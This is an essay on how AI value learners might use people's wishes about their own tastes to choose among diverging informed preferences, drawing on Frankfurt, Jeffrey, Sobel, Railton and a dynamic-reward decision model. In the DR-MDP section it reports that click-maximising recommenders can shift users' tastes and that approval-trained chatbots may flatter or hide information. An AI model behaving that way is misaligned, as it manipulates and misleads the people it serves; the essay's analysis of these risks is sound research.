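# Wanting to Want: Second-Order Preferences About Acquiring Tastes as a Guide for Value Learners

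## Tastes, wishes about tastes, and what a value learner does

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from their choices, statements and other evidence, then acts on the result. Some value learners aim at what the person wants now, and others at what the person would want after trying the options. The second kind runs into trouble because trying things changes what people like. One proposed solution is for the value learner to use a person's wishes about their own tastes to decide which of their possible future tastes to serve. For example, many people who dislike exercise wish they enjoyed it, and people who find classical music dull sometimes wish they could hear in it what others hear. Such a wish is a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have.

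### From choices to values

Suppose Dana has a free hour each evening, when she can watch television, go for a run or listen to classical music. She rates how much she currently enjoys an hour of each out of 10: television 6, running 2 and classical music 3. These ratings reflect her tastes. A taste is a disposition to enjoy or dislike a kind of activity for itself, whatever it does for the person's health or reputation. Dana's ranking of television over running is a first-order preference, which is a preference among activities or outcomes.

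A value learner usually sees Dana's evenings and not her ratings. To get from one to the other it needs an assumption about how liking turns into choosing. The most common one in AI research, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, on which the chance that a person picks an option $c$ grows exponentially with the utility the person expects from it:

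$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $U(c)$ is the utility of the option, $\mathbb{E}$ is an expectation, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. If Dana's ratings are her utilities and $\beta$ is 1, the formula predicts television on 93.6% of evenings, classical music on 4.7% and running on 1.7%. A value learner does this calculation in reverse, finding the utilities that make Dana's record most probable. It infers a four-point gap between television and running, so it turns on the television.

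Much of applied AI follows this pattern. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has people compare pairs of outputs, fits a model of their preferences to the comparisons, and trains the system to score well on that model. Many recommender systems treat whatever a user is most likely to engage with as what they find most rewarding.

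The weak point is the expectation sign, because Dana's choices reflect the utility she *expects*. If she has never tried pottery, her record contains at most her guess about it, and would look the same whether she would have loved or hated an evening class. Dana may also switch on the television mainly because she did so yesterday, but the formula can only explain that habit as utility she expects from television. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of research on another problem, present bias, which is the tendency to overweight immediate gratification. People plan to wait for something better, then reverse themselves as the moment of choice arrives. If Dana plans on Sunday to run on Monday and then stays on the sofa, a system that copies her Monday behaviour favours that choice over her Sunday plan without justification.

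More data of the same kind would not solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a bias towards simple explanations does not let a learner rule out absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that a person is systematically choosing what they like least. The learner needs information besides the choices. Asking Dana helps, but the way a question is asked can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the odds are identical.

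### Informed preference, and where it works

The usual solution is to keep preferences as the target but use informed ones, which are what a person would prefer after adequate information about the options or adequate experience of them. A system that aims at informed preferences estimates what Dana would choose if she knew what pottery was like, instead of concluding from her neglect of pottery that she wouldn't value it.

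Researchers have built versions of this. One line of work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe assumes that a person has fixed underlying preferences and is still discovering them, so the system can help with the discovery and treat those preferences as its target. Another has the system correct for the person's false beliefs about the world. The same approach might extend to estimating what people would come to want if they thought harder. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people whose moral judgments shifted over time: where participants were learning their own preferences as they decided, their later decisions are the well-formed ones, and an AI should follow those.

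A first bite of mango shows why the repair is attractive. Someone who has never eaten mango thinks it equally likely that they would rate it 8 or 2, so its expected value to them is 5. They taste it, rate it 8, and from then on choose it over anything they rate 7. Their preferences have changed in the sense that they now pick mango where they would have picked something else, but they were always someone who would like mango.

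Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on the foundations of decision theory, gave this kind of change a precise form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences. Each possible world $w$ (each complete way things might be) has a value $u(w)$ for the person, and the value of an option $X$ is the average of those values, weighted by how probable each world is if $X$ is true:

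$$U(X) = \sum_{w} u(w)\, P(w \mid X)$$

Learning something changes the person's probabilities $P$ but not their values $u$. The bite of mango changed $P$ by ruling out the worlds in which mango tastes bad to this person. When a preference changes in this way, the later preference has a clear claim to authority, because it rests on the same values as the earlier one and on better information.

### Where the repair becomes ambiguous

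Running is different because Dana has already been for runs. She knows what an hour of it is like for her, so her rating of 2 is accurate. If she ran three times a week for six months, she might well come to rate it 7. That would not show that the 2 had been a mistake, because her lungs, legs and habits of attention would have changed, and these changes would alter how a run feels to her. In Jeffrey's terms, the natural description is that $u$ has changed, which his model cannot represent because it holds $u$ fixed.

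So the phrase "what Dana would prefer if she had tried running" has no single meaning. If trying means one run, she would prefer television, but if it means six months, she may prefer running. How much Dana runs helps shape her preference, whereas a second or tenth bite of mango mostly confirms the first.

Some economists would explain Dana's case without a change of taste, but their explanation would help a value learner little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the influential 1977 argument of George Stigler and Gary Becker that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising all fit with stable preferences, and that only information, prices and incomes change. On this view, one could say that Dana has always liked pleasant exertion and that running becomes less uncomfortable for her as she gets fitter. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that such models can cover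 every change of preference. Even if they could, the value learner would still have to decide whether to value running by the discomfort it causes Dana while she is unfit or by the discomfort it would cause her if she were fit.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a finer sorting. Its authors list five ways in which preferences change:

- *Adaptation*: people come to want what is available to them. Someone who lives far from any concert hall may stop caring about concerts.
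- *Drift*: tastes wander over the years for no particular reason.
- *Learning*: people find out facts about the world, or about what they find pleasant.
- *Reflection*: people reconsider what they want and revise it.
- *Volition*: people change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form so as to appreciate it better, or by taking up a new way of life.

Informed preference works well for learning and fairly well for reflection, since in both cases the later preference is better supported than the earlier one. It doesn't help with drift or volition, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the new preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the old. They call this the challenge of genuine value change. Adaptation poses a further problem because the surroundings people adapt to may be oppressive or addictive.

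Real cases mix learning with changes in taste. Six months of running would teach Dana some facts, such as that the stitch in her side goes away after the third week, but it would also change what she likes. This makes it tempting to apply the repair in the wrong places, because it is easy to give the whole change the authority that only the learning should have.

A value learner also can't avoid influencing the tastes it is trying to learn. Kanwal and Tran review studies showing that after people choose something, they tend to value it more and the rejected option less, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A system that suggests a run on Tuesday and another on Thursday is therefore helping to produce the taste it will later measure. Relying on Dana's current preferences does not avoid this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that optimizes for current preferences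 may shift or manipulate them, and that nobody has a settled account of which shifts are legitimate.

### Preferences about preferences

Dana has a view on the matter herself. She wishes she enjoyed running.

The philosophical vocabulary for such wishes comes mainly from Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do or not do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire a second-order desire. He thought that many animals have first-order desires but only humans have second-order ones. Neither kind has to come with a feeling, and people can be unaware of their desires or wrong about them, which matters for a system that relies on what people report.

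Frankfurt then distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to govern what one does. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly lock it away before the craving starts. His second-order desire is genuine, but handing him the drug would be a terrible way to satisfy it. Most people who want to want something also want the desire to move them to act. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, for example, wants that desire to prevail over his others. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will.

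Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Wantons include young children and animals, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may be clever and deliberate at length about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires prevails. Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts, whose cases are summarized in course notes from Pomona College. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to want it. The wanton addict also takes the drug, and may even feel a competing desire to stop, but has no preference about which desire prevails. An observer who recorded only their drug use might find no difference between them.

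Three years later Jeffrey recast the idea as a comparison in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). In his theory people rank propositions, including ones they have no power over. He remarks in a later text, *Decision*, that one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that nothing one does will affect the weather. "Dana prefers running to television" is also a proposition, so Dana may rank it above "Dana prefers television to running" even though the second is true. That ranking is a second-order preference in the strict sense. Some authors say "meta-preference" instead.

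Dana can coherently like television better and still want a preference that would lead her away from it. Her rating of 2 is for an hour of running that she does not enjoy. She has not rated an hour of running that she does enjoy, and she could rank that above an hour of television while ranking tonight's run, which she would not enjoy, well below it.

The second-order preference at issue for value learners is narrower than either author's general notion. A wish to acquire a taste is a wish to come to enjoy something one does not enjoy now. Enjoyment and desire don't always go together. Some people run for the sake of their hearts and hate every minute, while others love running once they have started but can seldom make themselves start. Frankfurt's distinction still applies to wishes about enjoyment. Dana might be curious, like the physician, about what runners feel, but more likely she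 wants a liking for running that gets her to run.

### What the wish might settle

Philosophers disagree about how much authority such wishes have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some use second-order preferences to criticize first-order ones, so that an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking has a preference that fails by the addict's own standards. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) rejects the idea that second-order preferences override first-order ones. It argues that they bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences. On this view, Dana's wish gives her no reason to run tonight if the run would leave her tastes unchanged.

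For a value learner, that restriction excludes less than one might expect. A system that fills an hour of Dana's day for months is always either changing her tastes or maintaining them, and another hundred evenings of television would maintain them.

Another doubt is whether tastes that people acquire on purpose are genuine. The encyclopedia relates Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras that his brand sells so that he can do his job well. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire, which suggests to Millgram that it was never genuine. The example is persuasive about desires that depend on thinking the object worthwhile, but it seems less persuasive about enjoyment. If Dana comes to love running, remembering that she set out to love it will probably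 not stop her from enjoying it.

Suppose, then, that Dana's wish carries some weight. After six months of running she might favour running, and after six months of concerts she might favour classical music. Each later Dana would have tried something the present one has not and could call her own preference the informed one, but they would disagree about how to spend the free hour. A value learner meant to serve Dana's informed preferences needs a rule for choosing which later Dana to follow. May that rule use the wish she has tonight?

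## Why trying things yields several informed selves that disagree

A value learner needs Dana's wish only if the question of what she would prefer after trying everything has several answers, because the wish is used to choose between them. Philosophers have studied this question because many of them wanted to define what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew all about their options. If that definition had worked as they hoped, a value learner could aim at one set of informed preferences and ignore Dana's wish.

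### Full-information accounts of a person's good

The idea goes back at least to 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's future good with what that person would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 recount this history in a LessWrong essay. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Sidgwick's requirement that the forecast be "emotional as well as intellectual". Knowing facts about pottery would therefore not be enough, because the person would also have to grasp how an evening at the wheel feels. Richard Brandt developed a modern version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). John Rawls and John Harsanyi proposed similar theories, and Peter Railton had the informed self say what it would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call these theories full-information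 accounts.

Sobel argues that informed wants should count for more than actual ones because a want formed in ignorance is for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He compares idealizing a person's wants to running a careful ice cream tasting, in which the testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time and vary the order. The testers only have to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, so they don't need to know beforehand which one ought to win.

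An ice cream tasting works because a spoonful of peach barely changes the taster. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how the demand for information turns, by small steps, into a demand for a different person. A man who wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job gains nothing by getting it, so we must correct false beliefs. A lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat lacks a fact that would change his mind, so we must also correct ignorance. Someone may believe friends who praise opera and still not want to attend until they have heard some. Other pleasures need training or a change of character. For example, a shy person would have to become bolder to enjoy stand-up comedy.

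The later steps change the person as well as informing them, even though each looks like the correction of one more mistake, and a person can change in more than one way. Noggle says that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly he might leave philosophy for an M.B.A. Truth gives a neutral standard for correcting beliefs, but he sees no standard for correcting character traits that doesn't already assume what is good for the person.

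### Everything has to come in some order

Sobel now defends subjectivism, the view that a person's desires determine what is good for them, but he earlier wrote one of the most influential attacks on it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls that attack, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years. Its argument rests on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias.

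In the 2009 paper, Sobel recalls the example of first kisses, which shows how the two claims combine. A person's first kiss might have gone in many ways. To compare them, an informed judge would have to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody, but after trying one, the judge has already kissed somebody.

The judge could compare the lives by living all of them in sequence and remembering each one, which Sobel calls the serial version. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, uses the assassination of John F. Kennedy to illustrate a problem with this approach. If every life includes 1963, the news can shock the judge only once. In the remaining lives she already knows what is coming, so she never learns how those lives feel to the people living them.

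The amnesia version removes that problem by wiping the judge's memory after each life, so that a first kiss feels like the first in every life, and restoring all the memories at the end. Sobel worries that she may then misjudge the lives, because suddenly recalling a life from an outlook shaped by many others may be very unlike living it. He also suspects that the procedure could drive her insane, and that even if she stayed sane, she might be too unlike the original person to speak for them.

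The worry about insanity is weaker for a value learner, which could estimate Dana's reactions to many lives without making any one mind live through them all. The worry about recollection doesn't depend on human mental limits in the same way, because whoever compares the lives has to do so from some outlook, and different lives would give Dana different outlooks.

Connie Rosati argued this point in a 1995 paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. In a review, Norlin (1995) describes her example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so chameleon-like that no personality remained to prefer one over the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a judge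 is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. That seems right, but a judge who is hard to imagine is still awkward for a designer to specify.

Two further objections concern how a person is made informed. Don Loeb argued in 1995 that the number of repetitions matters because, as Campbell reports, a judge who repeats an experience many times may become bored, bitter or indifferent. It is unclear how many concerts Dana should attend before anyone asks her informed opinion. J. David Velleman had argued more generally in 1988 that nobody can know everything, so making a person fully informed would require altering their psychology. This could be done in many different ways, which could leave the person with different desires.

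### Dana's three informed selves

The same thing happens in Dana's case, though it is much smaller than a comparison of whole lives. Suppose she tries television, running and classical music in three ways. In the first trial history, she samples each briefly. In the second, she spends three months on the trial and begins with running, which takes up most of her evenings, so she is a committed runner by the time she goes to the concerts. In the third, she also spends three months but begins with a music course, and her runs later feel like time away from listening. Here is how she rates an hour of each activity afterwards.

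| Informed self | Trial history | Television | Running | Classical music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A brief trial of everything | **6** | 3 | 3 |
| R | Three months that begin with running | 4 | **8** | 3 |
| M | Three months that begin with a music course | 4 | 2 | **8** |

All three selves have tried everything, and each is right about what an hour of each activity is like for her, yet they put different activities first. R can complain that B gave up before her legs had adjusted, and M can complain that R went to few concerts and didn't listen closely. These complaints are fair, but no trial history avoids all of them, because each evening spent on one activity leaves less time for the others.

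Longer trials might not make the selves agree. If R now took the music course, she would be a runner who had learned to listen, and she might differ from a listener who had learned to run. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. If Dana spends each quarter of a year on one of the three activities, she can fill the year in 81 ways.

Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices, and an obvious response is to combine the three selves' ratings. Adding them gives television 14, classical music 14 and running 13. If M rated running 3 instead of 2, all three activities would tie. Adding the ratings also assumes that an 8 from R means the same as an 8 from M. Muehlhauser and crazy88 liken the difficulty of comparing the selves' ratings to the old difficulty of comparing well-being between people.

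They suggest a parliament instead, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of the person who had developed along different paths, then let them vote and trade. B, R and M might agree to divide up the week. But someone has to decide which versions to include, and a parliament with ten runners and one listener would presumably favour running. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also recognise this danger, warning that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to a person would drive them insane.

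### How much of the disagreement is harmless

One reply is that a good theory should leave some questions open. The word "bald" has borderline cases, and a theory of baldness that settled every one of them would be suspect. Perhaps a person's good has borderline cases too, and if some informed selves favour running while others favour music, neither is better for Dana. The selves would still agree on many things. B, R and M would presumably all rank an hour on hold to the phone company last, so a value learner could safely rule it out.

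This reply works best when the options are nearly tied. Dana's selves disagree by wide margins: B prefers her favourite to anything else by three points, and R and M prefer theirs by four. A system that followed M while Dana was becoming R would fill her evenings with something she rates 3. The choice also tends to confirm itself, since months of running would produce a Dana who approves of running. A system that may follow any of the selves could also follow whichever is easiest to satisfy.

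Campbell offers a different solution, which is to ask which life feels most satisfying from the inside rather than which life the judge prefers. The judge lives each life under amnesia and compares the lives in pairs, giving two points for a win and one for a tie. Campbell argues that different judges should reach the same ranking because the satisfaction is already there in each life and the judge only has to notice it. Campbell concedes to Rosati that nobody can feel a philanthropist's delight and a sadist's delight at the same moment, but people easily compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully taste both at once.

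If each life consists of the activity that its self likes best, the runner's and the listener's evenings are worth 8 an hour and the television watcher's 6. Campbell's scoring then gives 3 points to the running life, 3 to the musical life and none to television. That is some progress, but running and music are still tied. The scoring also abandons preference as the standard. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that a fully informed person might not want it for themselves. Campbell can accept this because the thesis is about how good a life feels. A value learner that aims at what Dana would prefer can't so easily switch to measuring how good her life would feel.

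Replacing preferences with objective worth would not remove the difficulty either. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set the standard, and argues that it also affects theories that use preferences only to break ties. If being married and being unmarried are equally worthy, such a theory lets the person's preference decide between them. But if that preference depends on which life they choose, the tie-breaker changes with the choice. The same problem could arise with running and classical music, which might well be equally worthy too.

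Other replies lower the standard for informed preferences. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person can know, in which case the theory would not need Rosati's chameleon. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish defining what is good for someone from finding it out. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out can be useful even if it sometimes errs. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doubts in a later postscript to the 1994 paper that subjectivism needs a single mind to hold so much experience.

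These replies do a lot to defend the theories, but they help less with Dana's problem. That problem doesn't depend on omniscience, because R and M each know only what an ordinary person could learn in three months. If no single mind has to hold both sets of experiences, the value learner still has to decide which of the two minds to follow.

### Dynamic rewards and normative ambiguity

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into mathematics. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores what happens. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family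 of them:

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{r_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state, which includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate things, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now gives the probability that action $a_t$ leads from world state $s_t$ and cognitive state $\theta_t$ to world state $s_{t+1}$ and cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$.

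A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward it can be expected to bring over $H$ steps, as one version of the person, $\theta$, scores it:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + r_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\right]$$

The policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $V_\theta$.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every $\theta$ that the person could reach. Different ratings alone do not make a problem ambiguous. If B, R and M gave different scores but all put running first, a policy of running every evening would be optimal for all three.

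Dana's problem is ambiguous, as a simple version shows. Let $\Theta$ contain B, R and M, and let the value learner choose one activity for each quarter of a year. Dana starts the year as B. A quarter of running turns her into R, a quarter of music turns her into M, and television leaves her tastes unchanged. Each quarter counts as one rating. B gives her highest score, 24, to a year of television. R and M each have a top score of 32, which R gives to a year of running and M to a year of music.

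To get an answer, a designer has to say whose ratings count and when. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that follows how tastes would shift without the AI and another that requires every self to be at least as well off as without it. Four others bear directly on the choice among Dana's selves:

- *Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's tastes at that step: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$
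- *Final reward* scores every step by the tastes the person ends up with: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$
- *Initial reward* scores every step by the tastes the person started with: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$
- *Privileged reward* scores every step by the tastes of one version, $\theta^*$, whom the designer considers the right one: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$

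The totals for Dana's year are as follows, with the best plans in bold. No mixture of activities beats them.

| Objective | Television all year | Running all year | Music all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 24 | **27** | **27** |
| Final reward | 24 | **32** | **32** |
| Initial reward | **24** | 12 | 12 |
| Privileged reward, $\theta^*$ = R | 16 | **32** | 12 |
| Privileged reward, $\theta^*$ = M | 16 | 8 | **32** |

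Under real-time reward, running gives Dana 3 in the first quarter and 8 in each quarter after that, while television gives her 6 every quarter. Television is still ahead after two quarters, by 12 to 11, but running has the higher total from the third quarter on. Music yields the same reward as running, so the objective favours changing Dana's tastes but does not determine which new taste she should acquire. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time implicitly optimize something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Such a system can get more clicks by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

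Final reward gives the system even more freedom, since it ignores what Dana thought along the way. A single quarter is enough to make running or music score 8 against television's 6. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people judge a chatbot's output only after reading it. A chatbot trained this way may learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

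Initial reward keeps Dana in front of the television, even if she would have been glad to change. If she had started the year as R, it would have kept her running. This effect is known as lock-in. But initial reward can also change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him to become one, but the life makes him averse to poetry. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still serving his initial preferences.

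Privileged reward avoids these results if the designer picks a good $\theta^*$. In the table, running wins if $\theta^*$ is R and music wins if it is M, so somebody has to answer Dana's question by other means before the designer can pick well.

### Why the numbers cannot pick a self

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could find the right self from the ratings and the transitions. They imagine an AI system that can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob currently doesn't want to see them and scores each exposure at −100. If the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them and would score each exposure at 100. Most people would say that the conspiracy theorist's opinion should not count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same mathematical structure and make the influence look desirable.

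We can apply the same test to Dana's table by replacing running with online slot machines and keeping every number the same. After a brief trial, Dana rates television 6 and the slots 3. After three months that begin with the slots, she rates television 4 and the slots 8. Many people who would let R speak for Dana would refuse to let the gambler do so, although the two have identical ratings and came about through identical transitions. Any formula that uses only those ratings and transitions must treat them alike.

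More data about Dana's tastes would not help, because the example already assumes complete knowledge of how each self rates each activity and how each self comes about. Carroll and colleagues make the same assumption and conclude that the difficulty comes from the fact that preferences change, not from uncertainty about them. Counting Dana's tastes as part of the state of the world does not help either. It turns the problem back into an ordinary decision process with a single reward function, but the designer must still decide whose ratings go into that function.

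The difference between the runner and the gambler must therefore lie outside the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, offers a suggestion in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88. He writes that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have his present values judge the future experiences, including any new desires they would lead him to have.

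The DR-MDP cannot directly represent such a judgment because its reward functions score what happens while Dana has certain tastes, not the change from one set of tastes to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest letting reward functions score those changes, so that people could express meta-preferences explicitly. For Dana, that would mean adding a score for becoming R and another for becoming M, which her ratings of 6, 3 and 3 do not include.

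## How a present wish can choose among the informed selves

A value learner can't determine from Dana's ratings whether to help her become R, the committed runner, or M, the keen listener, but it might be able to from her wishes about her own tastes. Suppose a friend describes the three informed selves to Dana and asks which she would most like to become. She ranks R first, then M, then B, who has sampled everything briefly and still prefers television. Under the proposal, the value learner uses this ranking to decide which self's preferences to serve.

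### The selection rule

A selection rule determines which informed self, or which mixture of them, a value learner should follow. The simplest one based on wishes has four steps:

1. List the trial histories that are feasible for the person.
2. Predict the informed self that each history would produce, and how that self would rate each activity.
3. Find out which of those selves the person now wishes to become.
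4. Follow that self's preferences.

In symbols, let $H$ be the set of feasible trial histories and $s(h)$ the self that history $h$ would produce. Let $W(s)$ be higher the more the person now wishes to become $s$, and let $r_s(a)$ be the rating that $s$ gives an hour of activity $a$. The value learner finds a self $s^*$ and then an activity $a^*$:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \,\in\, \{s(h)\,:\,h \in H\}} W(s) \qquad\qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; r_{s^*}(a)$$

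Of Dana's three selves, R has the highest $W$, and R rates running highest, so the value learner suggests a run. This is the privileged-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues describe, except that Dana rather than the designer picks the privileged self.

Her wish also separates R from the online gambler, which the ratings could not do. Dana would presumably rank the gambler below even B, so a value learner using this rule would help her become a runner but not a gambler.

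Whoever draws up the list of histories has a good deal of power over the choice, even though the first two steps look purely factual. Dana might most like to become someone who loves both running and music. If a slower plan that alternated between the two would produce that person, leaving it off the list would needlessly force Dana to choose between R and M. If no plan would produce that person, Dana has to rank the selves she could become.

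In the fourth step, the value learner has to take Dana through the trial history that leads to R before it acts on everything R prefers. R might want to run ten miles on a Sunday, but Dana would hurt herself if she tried that tomorrow.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The third step treats a wish about tastes as evidence of what a person values. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, first published 1989) goes further and holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. If Dana wants to want to run, she already values running, although she doesn't yet want to run. Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Because this theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, it suits a value learner, which can gather evidence about Dana's psychology but has no separate access to what is valuable.

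For Lewis, Dana's wish tonight is enough to show that she values running. But running is a value only if people like her would be disposed to have the same wish under ideal conditions, which include imagining a runner's life as fully as possible. The selection rule drops this requirement and uses the wish Dana has now.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early plan for advanced AI, also uses people's wishes about themselves. It proposes that such a system should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky illustrates the last condition with a man called Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he has to stop Steve from hurting others, but an AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes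 to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's "volition", meaning what Fred would want after this kind of extrapolation.

Under another clause in the plan, our wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This means the AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what follows from the desires that do. Dana could likewise want a liking for running to count, if she acquires it, but not want a liking for slot machines to count.

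Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wants are, and he thinks a wish to be a better person can reduce or increase it. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into many later decisions. Dana's wish reduces the spread because she has a clear favourite. If she were torn between R and M, her wish would be divided too, so asking her wouldn't settle the disagreement between the selves.

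Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* applies a similar idea to learning from behaviour. Armstrong starts from revealed preferences, the preferences a person's choices appear to show, and adds a term for bias. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as bias. People procrastinate although they would rather get on with their tasks, and some are prejudiced without wanting to be. Young people often don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. A system that only watches behaviour could interpret each of these as a true preference or as a mistake.

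Armstrong answers that something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. So the value learner may not call Dana's evenings watching television a mistake just because running is healthier. It needs some sign that Dana herself would disown her liking for television. Armstrong assumes that higher-order preferences take precedence over lower ones because it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other, but this doesn't settle whether they deserve that precedence.

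Armstrong points out that endorsement has its own weakness, because an AI can influence what people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. One precaution is to rely on evidence that the system could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. For Dana, this would mean giving more weight to a wish she expressed before she owned the system than to one that emerged after a month of its suggestions.

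### Who judges whom

Peter Railton's theory of a person's good also combines informed selves with wants about wants, but in his theory the informed self does the judging. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ has no use for more information, for example, because he already has all of it. A person's good is then, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

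In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Under the selection rule, Dana, as she is tonight, looks at the informed selves and says which one she would like to become. Asking her has a large advantage, because there is only one Dana tonight. If we asked the informed selves for advice instead, R would probably want Dana to want running and M would probably want her to want music, and we would have to choose whose advice to follow.

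In a footnote, Railton suggests that we could predict how A+ would feel by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he admits is a big "if". For Dana the order does matter, since starting with running leads to R and starting with music leads to M.

The change of direction also helps with an objection in Shemmer (2011), *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. An informed self needs some standard for deciding what to recommend. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, it would not follow that hard work is good for his actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence aims at a person's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define.

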